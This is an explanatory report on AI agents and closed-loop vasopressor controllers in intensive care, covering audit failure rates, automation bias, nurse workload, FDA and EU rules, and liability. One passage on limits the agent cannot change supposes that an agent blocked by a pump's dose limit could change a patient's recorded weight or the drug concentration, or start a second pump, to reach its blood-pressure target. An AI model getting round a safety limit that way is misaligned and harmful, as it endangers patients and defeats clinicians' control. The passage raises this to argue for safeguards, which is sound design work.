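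The audit was imperfect too. In severe cases it sent back 11.5% of the plans, or five to six of the 48 made each day, and 94.2% of the interventions restored safety. At that rate, one intervention per patient would fail about every three days. The auditor is itself a language model, and any errors it missed would add to these failures.

Neither VentAgent nor ICUGuardian, which only sends alerts, has controlled a pump or ventilator attached to a patient. Hao and colleagues say that medical agents in general are still at an early stage of moving from advising to acting. They intend VentAgent to support a clinician who stays in charge, and plan to try it next on a mechanical test lung.

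### Limits that the agent can't change

For clinical use, Hao and colleagues call for physical safeguards, such as pressure valves, that override the software. Drug dose limits likewise need to be set in the pump, where the agent has no permission to change them, because a limit it can change gives little protection.

The agent also has to be prevented from changing the numbers that the pump's dose limit depends on. If the pump limits norepinephrine per kilogram of body weight, an agent that could change a 70 kg man's recorded weight to 140 kg would double the permitted dose without changing the limit itself. It could get a similar result by changing the drug concentration entered in the pump, or by starting a second pump. An agent might do this without any harmful intention if it treated the blocked command as an obstacle to reaching the blood pressure target. The safest arrangement would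 let it request a rate for one drug on one pump, and reserve everything else for staff.

Even a perfect dose limit on the pump prevents only overdoses. Two of Festor and colleagues' four hazards are failures to treat, and those account for about 70% of the hazardous decisions they counted among clinicians. The limit can block a command for too much norepinephrine, but it doesn't help if the agent sends no command while the patient's mean arterial pressure is 50 mmHg. That case needs an independent pressure alarm and a person who can take over.

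## What happens to clinicians who supervise automation

Most safeguards for automatic infusion depend on a person to notice a problem, approve a change or take over. Working with automation can make people worse at all three. The FDA asks designers of closed-loop devices to plan for four such effects, and the case of the man with septic shock can illustrate each one.

- Automation bias is the tendency to believe an automatic system without checking it. The transducer has slipped, so the monitor shows a MAP of 85 when the true value is 70. The software proposes less norepinephrine, and the nurse approves the change without looking at the transducer.
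- Complacency means monitoring less often or less carefully because errors seem unlikely. After three quiet nights with the controller, the nurse looks at the dose every two hours instead of every half hour.
- Loss of situational awareness means knowing less about the patient or the machine because the machine now makes and carries out the decisions. The nurse can tell a doctor that the patient's MAP is 70, but not that his dose has doubled since midnight.
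- Skill degradation is the loss of ability that can follow when automation makes the same decisions day after day. A year later the controller fails, and a nurse who used to adjust norepinephrine smoothly by hand overshoots the target.

Automation bias is the best-documented effect. Researchers first described it in aviation and have since measured it in clinicians. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports a pilot experiment in which participants, mostly nurses, accepted half of the incorrect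 recommendations, although they reported trusting them less than the correct ones.

The other three effects are mostly inferences from other fields. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, another 2026 review, found that few studies mentioned skill loss or the difficulty of catching errors after automation has taken over, and that researchers had not tested either systematically over time. For intensive care, it cites one interview-style study suggesting that more automation may make errors harder to detect. A 2025 observational study linked AI assistance to a risk of skill loss in doctors who perform colonoscopies. Spotting a growth on a screen is a different skill from adjusting a vasopressor, so that study makes skill loss in an ICU plausible but doesn't show how large it would be.

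### Right and wrong dosing advice

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, put 38 ICU doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor assessed six patients with sepsis and chose doses of fluid and norepinephrine for the next hour. A screen then displayed "AI" recommendations that the researchers had written. Four were safe, and two were unsafe because they gave far too much or too little of one or both treatments. The doctors could revise their doses, and they said whether they would stop a machine from carrying out the recommendation.

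The doctors stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations and 29% of the 152 safe ones. About 13 unsafe doses would have gone ahead if nobody had asked for senior help. Counting those requests, the doctors caught 92% of the unsafe recommendations and missed about six. Seeing the advice led them to change their prescription in 46% of all cases.

The conditions made errors easier to catch than they would be on a ward. The unsafe doses were extreme, nobody was in a hurry, and the doctors knew that the system had never been tested prospectively. They had also committed to a dose of their own, which they could compare with the advice. Unsafe recommendations were also common, making up a third of the total. If only 10 in 1,000 were unsafe, doctors who behaved the same way would stop about eight of those 10 and 287 of the 990 safe ones. Only about one stop in 36 would then prevent an unsafe dose.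 Doctors who noticed this would probably stop fewer recommendations, both safe and unsafe.

Colleagues had little influence on the doctors' decisions. In one unsafe case per doctor, the researcher playing the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Two of the 38 doctors, both juniors, switched from stopping the unsafe dose to allowing it.

The screen also showed four kinds of explanation, including the measurements that had most influenced the advice and the predicted effect on short-term mortality. Eye-tracking glasses worked for 19 of the doctors. These doctors looked at the AI screen 37% more often when the advice was unsafe, but they did not look more at the explanations, the monitor or the chart. They seem to have recognised unsafe advice from the dose itself. This works for extreme errors, which most doctors can see at once. In a pilot reported in *Eye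 tracking insights into physician behaviour*, doctors agreed with 93% of the researchers' safe and unsafe labels.

An earlier experiment from the same group also found little benefit from explanations. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 ICU doctors prescribed for patients described on a computer. AI advice shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml per hour without an explanation and 85 with one. It shifted the vasopressor dose by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute either way. Doctors who rated the explanations as useful did not follow the advice more closely. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that explanations can sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. A hospital has no good reason to count explanations as a safeguard unless a test with wrong advice shows that they help.

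In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) used a real AI system that made mistakes of its own. On stored records, its treatment choices scored better than the doctors' overall, but the advantage disappeared in several kinds of complicated cases. The researchers showed each of 228 US critical care physicians four to six such cases online, with 14 to 16 possible treatments per case. A panel of five specialists had already rated every treatment.

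Without advice, the physicians chose one of the top-rated treatments 47.1% of the time. Those who received the AI's single recommendation did so 56.3% of the time, an improvement that could be due to chance. Always following that recommendation would have yielded a top-rated treatment 31.8% of the time. The advised physicians did far better than the AI, and this difference is much harder to attribute to chance.

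Physicians who saw the advice chose exactly the recommended treatment 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% for unaided physicians. The increase was not clearly smaller when the advice was poor, which looks like automation bias. But when the advice was poor, many others chose a treatment close to the recommended one, such as the same fluid with a different vasopressor plan, and those choices were top-rated far more often than less similar ones. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), an earlier experiment with 24 ICU clinicians, found a similar tendency to accept the fluid advice and adjust the vasopressor.

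Some physicians wrote that the advice made them think harder about the patient. One "felt like someone else was watching over me". Sivaraman and colleagues had expected that less direct advice would better protect independent judgement, but physicians who saw two or three options to consider scored 47.9%, and those who saw only options to avoid scored 42.9%. A wrong recommendation can evidently improve a decision if it prompts a doctor to reconsider. Reconsidering takes time, and these physicians spent a median of 106 seconds on each case.

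### Approving every change

If a level-three controller proposes a new norepinephrine rate every five minutes, the nurse has to make 12 confirmations an hour for each patient. With two patients, that is 24 an hour, or 288 in a twelve-hour shift. The 187 audible alarms per bed per day at UCSF come to about eight an hour, or 16 for two beds. Together, the confirmations and alarms would interrupt a nurse with two patients about 40 times an hour, or once every 90 seconds.

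| Task for a nurse with two patients | Times per hour |
|---|---|
| Changing the rate by hand, as often as in the Lyon heart surgery trial | 13 |
| Approving a proposal every five minutes | 24 |
| Hearing audible alarms at the UCSF rate | 16 |
| Reviewing the dose on a running controller once an hour | 2 |

Approving every change would therefore require almost twice as many actions as doing the job by hand. The instructions for norepinephrine already call for a blood pressure check every five minutes, though, so each proposal could prompt a check that is due anyway. But checking the patient, the pressure wave and the transducer might take a minute per proposal, or 24 minutes of every hour. At the 106 seconds that the physicians needed for a complicated and unfamiliar case, it would take 42 minutes. At five seconds per proposal it would take two minutes, but the clinician would only have time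 to read a number and press a button.

None of these experiments ran long enough to show when nurses begin approving proposals without checking them, but it would probably be early. If one proposal in 1,000 is wrong, a nurse will see a wrong one about every three and a half shifts, and approving everything unchecked will be right 99.9% of the time. Nurses discount alarms because most need no action, and they would have as good a reason to approve proposals unchecked, since most are correct. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to software more when its output is harder to check, and walking to another bed to look at a transducer is much harder than pressing a button.

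A hospital could check the pump's log for signs that nurses are approving changes by reflex. If the typical delay before approval falls to two seconds, or if nurses approve changes from another room, they are probably not checking them. A high approval rate alone is weak evidence, because nurses would also approve most proposals from very accurate software. A better test would be to insert wrong proposals during a simulation and measure whether nurses catch them.

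Even a careful nurse may add little as a check on the software if both rely on the same number. If a transducer slips, for example, both would accept the same false reading. *Clinical Reasoning, Pathophysiology, and Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care* makes this point about doctors and language models, whose agreement is not independent confirmation when both reason from the same data.

According to the same framework, cognitive forcing functions, which make people think before they accept advice, can reduce over-reliance. For example, the pump could require the nurse to enter a cuff pressure before it displays the proposed dose. Nobody could do that 24 times an hour, but it would be reasonable twice a shift. This is a reason to ask for approval only of unusual changes, as Merouani and colleagues did in their septic shock trial.

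A nurse who supervises a running controller doesn't have to make routine confirmations, but then nothing regularly draws the nurse's attention to the treatment, and the nurse has to look up the trend in the dose. In the example of the patient who bled into his abdomen, a nurse reviewing the dose every hour would have found it at four times its starting value, but up to 40 minutes after an alarm set to go off when the dose doubled. Reviews are also easy to postpone when nothing has gone wrong for weeks, so they can add to such an alarm but not replace it.

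### When control returns to the nurse

Suppose a patient has been getting worse for an hour, and the controller has raised his norepinephrine from 6 to 11 micrograms per minute to keep his mean arterial pressure near 70 mmHg. At 3:12 a.m. the arterial line loses its signal. The pump sounds an alarm and holds the rate at 11, which may soon be too little. When the nurse arrives four minutes later, the blank pressure reading and steady infusion look like a broken sensor on a stable patient.

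A usable handover would fit on one screen:

- Automatic control stopped at 03:12. Arterial pressure signal lost.
- Norepinephrine is running at 11 micrograms per minute and will stay there.
- Last reliable MAP: 68 at 03:11. Target: 70.
- Dose raised from 6 to 11 since 02:10.
- Measure pressure with the arm cuff now.

The fourth line matters most because it prompts the nurse to look for a cause as well as a loose cable. The total amount of drug, the full pressure history and the steps for restarting automatic control can be one touch away. A nurse who has to search four menus for the current rate may not have time to act.

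Nurses who take over from an automatic pump also need to know whether to trust its last dose. *Brain protective ventilation in acute brain injury patients*, a trial of automatic ventilators, always recorded manual ventilation first, because earlier work had shown that staff who take over from an automatic ventilator tend to copy its last settings. Copying makes sense if the machine was working well and lost its connection, but it is dangerous if the machine was wrong, for instance if a slipped transducer had led it to cut the norepinephrine. The handover should therefore flag any reading that was in doubt before the fault.

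There is little direct evidence on how well ordinary staff take over from a vasopressor controller. In two of the ICU trials, an investigator stayed with the patient throughout, so no nurse had to take over alone while caring for two other patients. Nurses could keep their skills by regularly adjusting the drug by hand, but patients might then spend more time below their target blood pressure. The FDA suggests letting trainees experience automation failures and their own complacency in practice sessions, which puts no patient at risk. But a simulator can't reproduce several uneventful nights in a row, when complacency is most likely.

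### Does automation save work?

The case for automation starts with the limits of manual control. Felippe and colleagues write that clinicians typically take more than two minutes to respond when blood pressure drops, and that watching the pressure and adjusting the dose compete with their other tasks. A nurse who didn't have to change the infusion rate 13 times an hour could turn a patient, talk to a family or notice that someone is becoming confused.

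Automatic ventilators have had far more trials than automatic vasopressor pumps. *Effects of closed loop ventilation on ventilator settings* (Goossen, Schultz and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 51 randomised trials. Only 16 reported anything about workload, and 15 of those found an improvement, usually fewer manual changes to the ventilator. One trial also found that staff spent less time at the machine. The reviewers concluded that nobody had studied workload in enough detail. Counting manual changes leaves out the time staff spend learning the system, watching it and checking its decisions.

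Two large trials of automatic ventilation were published in 2025. According to Schultz, Buiteman-Kruizinga and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond equipoise*, neither found that it improved the main patient outcome, and neither measured staff workload, although reducing it is one purpose of the technology. Schultz and Buiteman-Kruizinga, who worked on one of the trials, and their colleagues argue that if two treatments have the same results and one takes twice the nursing time, a hospital short of staff should not treat them as equal. They accept that automation might increase the work or merely move it, and want future trials to make staff burden a main outcome.

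The same argument applies to vasopressor controllers. In the trials, they kept blood pressure in the target range for more of the time, but without clear evidence of better survival, so saved nursing time might be their most important benefit. Patients would benefit only if nurses could spend that time on care. If the hospital gave each nurse a third patient instead, that patient would take up the saved time, and a fault in one controller would call the nurse away from two other patients rather than one.

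### What nurses object to

Employers often present AI as an answer to staff shortages. *Ushering in the next era of frontline nursing with AI*, by McKinsey, a consultancy that advises such employers, lists shortages, sicker patients and paperwork as their reasons for adopting it. Nearly 65% of the more than 500 US nurses McKinsey surveyed were using more AI tools than a year earlier, but it found that the basics of care had changed little.

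Wells and Park's *AI Comes for Nursing* (2026) calls the nurse shortage a myth. The report was written for the AI Now Institute, an advocacy and research group critical of the AI industry. Its claim is consistent with the closed ICU beds that Schultz and colleagues describe if enough people are qualified as nurses but too few will work in hospitals on current terms. In that case, more pay or lighter workloads might bring some back, but buying software would not. Mills Rodrigo's *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* reports that National Nurses United, a US union, wants legal limits on the number of patients per nurse. Fears about jobs have some basis. TechSpot's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* (2026) reports that, according to a union, AI software led directly to layoffs at a hospital in the Bronx.

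Wells and Park open with Susan, a fictional nurse whose shift combines the experiences of real nurses. She works a night she had asked to have off because she couldn't find anyone able to override the scheduling software. An alert from a remote nurse interrupts her with one patient and sends her to another, and she spends much of the shift correcting AI-written summaries. A composite can't show how common these problems are, and Susan does not run an infusion controller. But the complaint about overrides has some support from a union survey, reported by Advisory Board (2024), in which 40% of nurses at facilities with automated risk predictions could not change a score to reflect their own judgement. Nurses can still disregard a wrong score, but a pump they could not override would be far more dangerous because it could keep delivering a wrong dose.

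Brad Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, shares some of these concerns but is more hopeful. In an interview (Hagland, 2026, *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI*), he warned that tools developed without nurses can add to their work. He also saw promise in sepsis warnings that combine a slowly rising heart rate with a nurse's notes and an old diagnosis the patient forgot to mention. When a job is redesigned, he wants both an informatics specialist and a nurse who does that job to help. For an infusion controller, the bedside nurse would know how often staff draw blood through the arterial line, and so how often the controller will lose its signal for a harmless reason.

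The American Nurses Association says in its 2026 consensus report, according to HIT Consultant, that AI must never substitute for a nurse's clinical reasoning and ethical responsibility. A strict reading would rule out level four, since the controller replaces the nurse's repeated decisions about the dose. A looser reading would allow it as long as a nurse remained responsible for the patient and could stop the machine.

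Patricia Ball Dunlap, a nursing researcher quoted by the University of Minnesota, says that nurses who can't understand why an algorithm flagged a patient may struggle to meet their duty to protect that patient. Wells and Park add that hospitals often give no guidance on who is responsible when a tool makes an error. Requiring nurses to confirm an agent's actions could make this worse. If one of 288 approvals in a shift turns out to be harmful, the log will show the nurse's name and when they pressed the button, but not whether they had a minute to check or were holding another patient's airway open. Nurses at Allegheny General Hospital won guardrails on the use of AI in their new contract, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (2026).

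## What regulators require of alarms and automatic pumps

In the United States, the rules for software depend on whether it counts as a medical device. If it does, the company usually has to apply to the FDA before selling it. For most moderate-risk devices, the company files a 510(k) to show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A new type of device with low or moderate risk can go through the De Novo process. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which normally requires clinical evidence. Software that doesn't count as a device needs none of these.

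### When alert software counts as a device

In 2016, Congress excluded some decision support software from the definition through the 21st Century Cures Act. The agency explains how it interprets the exclusion in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). It revised this guidance on January 6, 2026, without seeking public comment, according to the National Law Review, and made a minor correction on January 29. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the corrected version, gives the four criteria that software must meet to avoid being a device:

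1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or signals or patterns from equipment such as a patient monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a test result or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that nobody has to rely mainly on the software.

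Most software that monitors ICU patients will fail at least one of these criteria. In the FDA's examples, a single blood pressure reading counts as medical information, but repeated readings form a pattern.

| Software | FDA's position |
|---|---|
| Lists several fluid options based on a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry | Not a device, if staff can review the basis |
| Predicts the risk of future cardiovascular events from a few standard measurements | FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules |
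| Makes the same prediction for the next 24 hours | Device |
| Detects sepsis from information about the patient and alerts staff | Device |
| Checks hourly oxygen and heart rate readings for deterioration and alerts staff | Device |

ICUGuardian, which also checks the record every hour, closely resembles the last example. It would almost certainly count as a device if a company sold it for use on patients. The deterioration index in the New Jersey study also seems to count as a device, since it recalculates risk every 15 minutes, partly from vital signs.

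The sepsis alert is a device even if it does not process monitor signals, because the decision is urgent. The FDA reasons that a professional making a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice, and that urgency increases automation bias. A good explanation therefore does not exempt an urgent alert. Leaving out the alarm does not exempt software either. For example, software that uses ECG reports and blood tests to identify patients who may be having a heart attack is also a device.

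This reasoning fits the 106 seconds that physicians typically spent on each sepsis case with AI advice. However, Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the FDA moved the test of urgency from the third criterion to the fourth without defining "time-critical". A warning about the next 24 hours counts as time-critical and a one-year prognosis does not, but the cutoff between them is unclear.

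The 2026 revision relaxed one rule. Software that gives a single recommendation used to fail the third criterion. The FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria. This does little for intensive care, because a program that recommends starting vasopressin this hour is still giving urgent advice, probably based on repeated pressure readings. The FDA's commissioner presented the revision as a cut in unnecessary regulation, but Covington sees no fundamental shift.

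### The alarms on the ward

Bedside monitors count as medical devices because they analyse the ECG and other signals. The international standard IEC 60601-1-8 sets requirements and tests for alarms in medical electrical equipment. It grades alarms as high, medium or low priority according to how serious the harm could be and how soon it could occur. Under the standard, any alert that serves to control a risk is an alarm condition, so a company can't avoid the tests by calling its warning of a lost pressure signal a "notification".

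A monitor can meet the standard and still sound hundreds of times a day, because the hospital chooses many of the settings, as UCSF did. The Joint Commission regulates those choices through accreditation. Its alarm goal took effect in two phases, in January 2014 and January 2016, according to Healthcare Facilities Today's *Joint Commission 2014 National Patient Safety Goals released*. On January 1, 2026, a new chapter of National Performance Goals replaced the safety goals but added no requirements, according to OR Manager's *Joint Commission releases National Performance Goal briefs* (2025).

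The alarm requirement is now NPG.01.05.01 in the Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025). A hospital must first identify its most important alarms. It has to consider the views of clinical staff, the danger if nobody responds, its own past incidents and published guidelines, and whether a given signal is needed or merely adds noise. It must then have written policies on:

- suitable settings, and when staff may change them
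- when staff may disable an alarm
- who has the authority to set limits, change them or turn them off
- who monitors alarms and responds to them
- how staff check that each alarm has the right settings, works and can be noticed

These policies address failures like the disabled crisis alarms at Massachusetts General Hospital, but they would not necessarily reduce the number of alarms. The requirement sets no maximum number of alarms, no minimum share that must be actionable and no response time, so a hospital with 300 alarms per bed per day could still comply. A numerical cap would also be risky, because the quickest way to meet it is to turn alarms off, including useful ones.

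A separate requirement obliges hospitals to write down the early warning signs of deterioration and how staff should respond to them, but not to have a rapid response team, which was an essential part of the New Jersey programme.

### Devices that change the dose

A controller that adjusts norepinephrine according to blood pressure is clearly a device. The FDA lists such systems in its September 2023 closed-loop guidance, alongside automatic insulin delivery, ventilators and anaesthesia machines. A level-three system is harder to classify because a nurse has to confirm each change. The definition covers devices that adjust treatment automatically, but the FDA also discusses devices with varying degrees of user involvement.

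The guidance is not binding, so a company can take another approach if it satisfies the law, including a binding regulation on how companies manage quality and design. Manufacturers seem to have wanted more detail in the guidance. Al-Faruque (2023), in *FDA updates physiologic closed-loop control final guidance with industry feedback*, reports that GE asked the FDA to list sensor calibration drift as a risk and that Medtronic asked it to list sensor failure. The final version includes both.

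The FDA wants a risk analysis that covers three kinds of hazard. Patient-related hazards include differences in how patients respond to the drug, changes in one patient's response over time, and the effects of other treatments. Device-related hazards include noisy signals, delays, lost connections and tampering. Use-related hazards arise when users trust the device too much or lose track of what it is doing.

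As part of this analysis, the company should identify where the device departs from accepted care. The FDA's example is a device that uses one measurement to adjust a treatment that clinicians adjust after a full assessment of the patient. A norepinephrine controller fits this example well because it has only MAP, while a doctor might also consider the patient's lactate, urine output and skin. The company would have to explain how the controller handles a patient whose MAP is normal but whose other signs are getting worse.

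When two controllers treat the same patient, their interaction needs its own analysis. Suppose one adjusts a sedative and the other norepinephrine. When the patient becomes restless, the first gives more sedative, which lowers his blood pressure, and the second responds with more norepinephrine. Each controller works as designed, but the patient ends up on higher doses of both drugs.

Entrance criteria are the information a device needs before it may start automatic control. The FDA leaves the details to the company. For the man with septic shock, reasonable criteria might be a clean arterial signal, a transducer that a nurse has just levelled, his weight, the drug concentration, his current dose and a target from his doctor. The clinician might also have to confirm that the patient is not bleeding. Strict criteria keep out patients whom the controller can't treat safely, but they also delay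 treatment while someone enters the information.

The FDA uses "exit criteria" to mean the information the device gives the user when automatic control ends, such as the patient's condition and the amount of drug delivered. If a fault ends automatic control, the device enters its fallback mode. The FDA expects the company to consider how long a user needs to react, and to verify that users can do the tasks the fallback mode leaves to them. The device must not hinder someone taking over.

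The FDA also recommends limiting the dose, how fast it changes and the total amount given, including the portion the body has not yet responded to. The limit on the total addresses the delay that made the hypothetical patient's blood pressure swing. The controller should follow the drug's approved label, and a log should record every mode change, every staff intervention and every setting staff enter.

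Much of this relies on IEC 60601-1-10, the international standard for developing closed-loop controllers in medical equipment. It covers how a company describes the controller's fallback mode, its log and the disturbances it must withstand. It also covers how the company specifies performance, such as how long the controller takes to settle at a new target and how far it overshoots. The standard addresses the development process rather than particular drugs, so the company still has to justify how much overshoot is acceptable for norepinephrine.

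### Testing on simulated patients and real nurses

The FDA accepts that companies cannot test every dangerous situation on animals or patients, so it allows them to submit evidence from computer models, which can supplement or sometimes replace those tests.

In entirely virtual testing, the patient, sensor, controller and pump are all software. A company could combine five levels of drug sensitivity, five delays, ten disturbances and four faults to get 1,000 scenarios. If each lasted 28.5 hours, the median treatment time in the septic shock trial, they would total 28,500 simulated hours, which a computer might run in a day. That is close to the 30,000 accident-free hours that would rule out a serious accident rate above one in 10,000 hours, but the two are not equivalent because the simulation contains only the faults somebody thought to include.

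The virtual patient also has to be realistic. The FDA says that the model used to evaluate a controller will generally differ from the one used to design it, and that the company should check the evaluation model against independent data. If engineers tune a controller for a three-minute delay and then test it on virtual patients with the same delay, it will pass whether or not real patients respond that way.

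Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects the real pump and controller to a simulated patient. It can expose slow connections and uneven pumping that a purely virtual test would miss. But it runs in real time. The 28,500 hours would take one test rig more than three years, so companies have to pick the scenarios most likely to cause trouble.

Human factors tests study the people who will use the device, usually in a simulation. But the FDA warns that errors caused by automation may be hard to predict and may appear only in real use. It wants test scenarios designed to reveal complacency and automation bias, with participants trained the same way as ordinary users. If the instructions rely on a nurse to notice an unsafe condition and step in, the company should provide test results showing that this works. A manual instruction to "check the transducer regularly" would not be enough. This is probably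 the most demanding part of the guidance for a vasopressor controller, because in two of the ICU trials an investigator was responsible for noticing unsafe conditions and stepping in.

The FDA's guidance has two large gaps because it makes no specific recommendations on clinical studies or machine learning. A company and the agency therefore have to agree on how many patients and hours are enough for a clinical study. For machine learning, the FDA tells companies to discuss their design and test plan with the agency, but it still asks them to describe the model, how they trained it, how they divided the data for training and testing, and whether the patients in the data resemble those the device will treat.

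The guidance does not rule out level five, but the developer of a language model that chose between fluid and vasopressin would have to justify it to regulators without a detailed standard to follow.

### What has reached the market

Sedasys, made by a Johnson & Johnson company, is the best-known automatic infusion system to have been approved and later taken off the market. It gave propofol, a sedative, to healthy adults having a colonoscopy or an examination of the upper digestive tract. It monitored the patient's oxygen, breathing and responses to prompts, and could automatically reduce or stop the drug if sedation became too deep. The FDA initially rejected it, then approved it in 2013. In 2016, Johnson & Johnson announced that it would stop selling the system because of poor sales, not a safety recall.

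The approval of Sedasys is a weak precedent for intensive care. Sedasys could usually respond safely to a problem by stopping propofol, because a healthy patient would then wake up, but stopping norepinephrine can be dangerous. Its withdrawal from the market also shows that hospitals may not buy an automatic system even after the regulator approves it.

In 2016, the FDA approved Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, which delivers insulin automatically, for people with type 1 diabetes aged 14 or over. Several competitors have followed. These systems use readings from a sensor under the skin to adjust background insulin, usually while the user is at home and able to respond to an alarm. Their approval doesn't cover insulin for ICU patients. In 2022, the FDA also approved GE software that automatically adjusts anaesthetic gas during surgery, for use with an anaesthesia professional present.

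No closed-loop vasopressor system appears to be on the market in the United States or Europe in late 2026. The controllers in the ICU trials were research systems used under special supervision. A product authorised for a narrow use could have gone unnoticed, because regulators do not publicise every authorisation widely, but there is no sign of one in routine intensive care.

### Two sets of rules in Europe

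In the European Union, a norepinephrine controller would fall under the Medical Device Regulation, which puts closed-loop systems that determine a patient's treatment in class III, the highest risk class. An independent testing organisation, called a notified body, must assess such a device before sale.

If the controller uses AI, the AI Act applies as well. AI in a medical device that needs a notified body's assessment counts as high-risk and must meet requirements for data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. A conventional PID controller would probably fall outside the Act, which is not meant to cover systems that only follow rules written by people. Two controllers could therefore pose the same danger to a patient, but only one would have to meet both the medical device rules and the AI Act.

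The European Union's high-risk rules for AI in medical devices do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them by a year, to August 2, 2028, because the technical standards and national oversight bodies were late. The regulation took effect on July 27, 2026, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the same start date for medical devices, and December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment and education. The Medical Device Regulation applies both before and after the high-risk rules start.

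The new regulation also lets the European Commission limit requirements of the AI Act where product law already gives equivalent protection. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) describes a Commission proposal from December 2025 that would go further, making the device rules the main framework for medical AI and reducing duplicate paperwork for companies. But the TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations that earn money from such assessments, warns in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that the reform could take medical devices out of the AI Act altogether. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reports that the European Parliament will vote in December 2026 on simplifying the device rules.

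### Who answers for harm

Suppose a transducer slips and a level-four controller responds by halving a patient's norepinephrine, causing brain damage. The manufacturer, the hospital and the nurse could each bear some responsibility.

- The maker may be liable if the design was defective or the warnings inadequate, for instance if the controller had no second check on the pressure and the manual did not mention the danger.
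- The hospital may be liable for poor training, bad maintenance or too few nurses, and usually also for the negligence of its employees.
- The nurse or doctor may be liable for falling below the standard of a reasonable professional, for example by ignoring an alarm.

More autonomy should shift responsibility towards the maker, because the software makes more of the decisions. A doctor who follows a bad recommendation at level two has still chosen the treatment, whereas at level four the software can halve the dose without anyone at the bedside deciding to do so. But courts apply general law on negligence and defective products rather than rules based on levels of autonomy, and they have had little opportunity to apply that law to vasopressor controllers.

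In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that premarket approval, the FDA's strictest review, blocks most claims under state law that a device's design or warnings were inadequate. Patients can still sue if the maker broke the FDA's requirements. Otherwise, a patient injured by a controller with this approval might have a claim mainly against the hospital and its staff. Makers of devices cleared through a 510(k) have much less protection.

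In Europe, by contrast, a new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and expressly treats software as a product. A patient has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. If technical complexity makes either point excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it, provided the patient shows that it is likely.

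In either system, much would depend on the device's log after an accident. The log could show whether the controller warned of a doubtful signal, who had set the dose limits and how soon someone responded. The FDA recommends that the instructions for a closed-loop device state who has access to the log. A hospital would do well to settle access before buying the device, because the maker may otherwise be the only party able to read the log.
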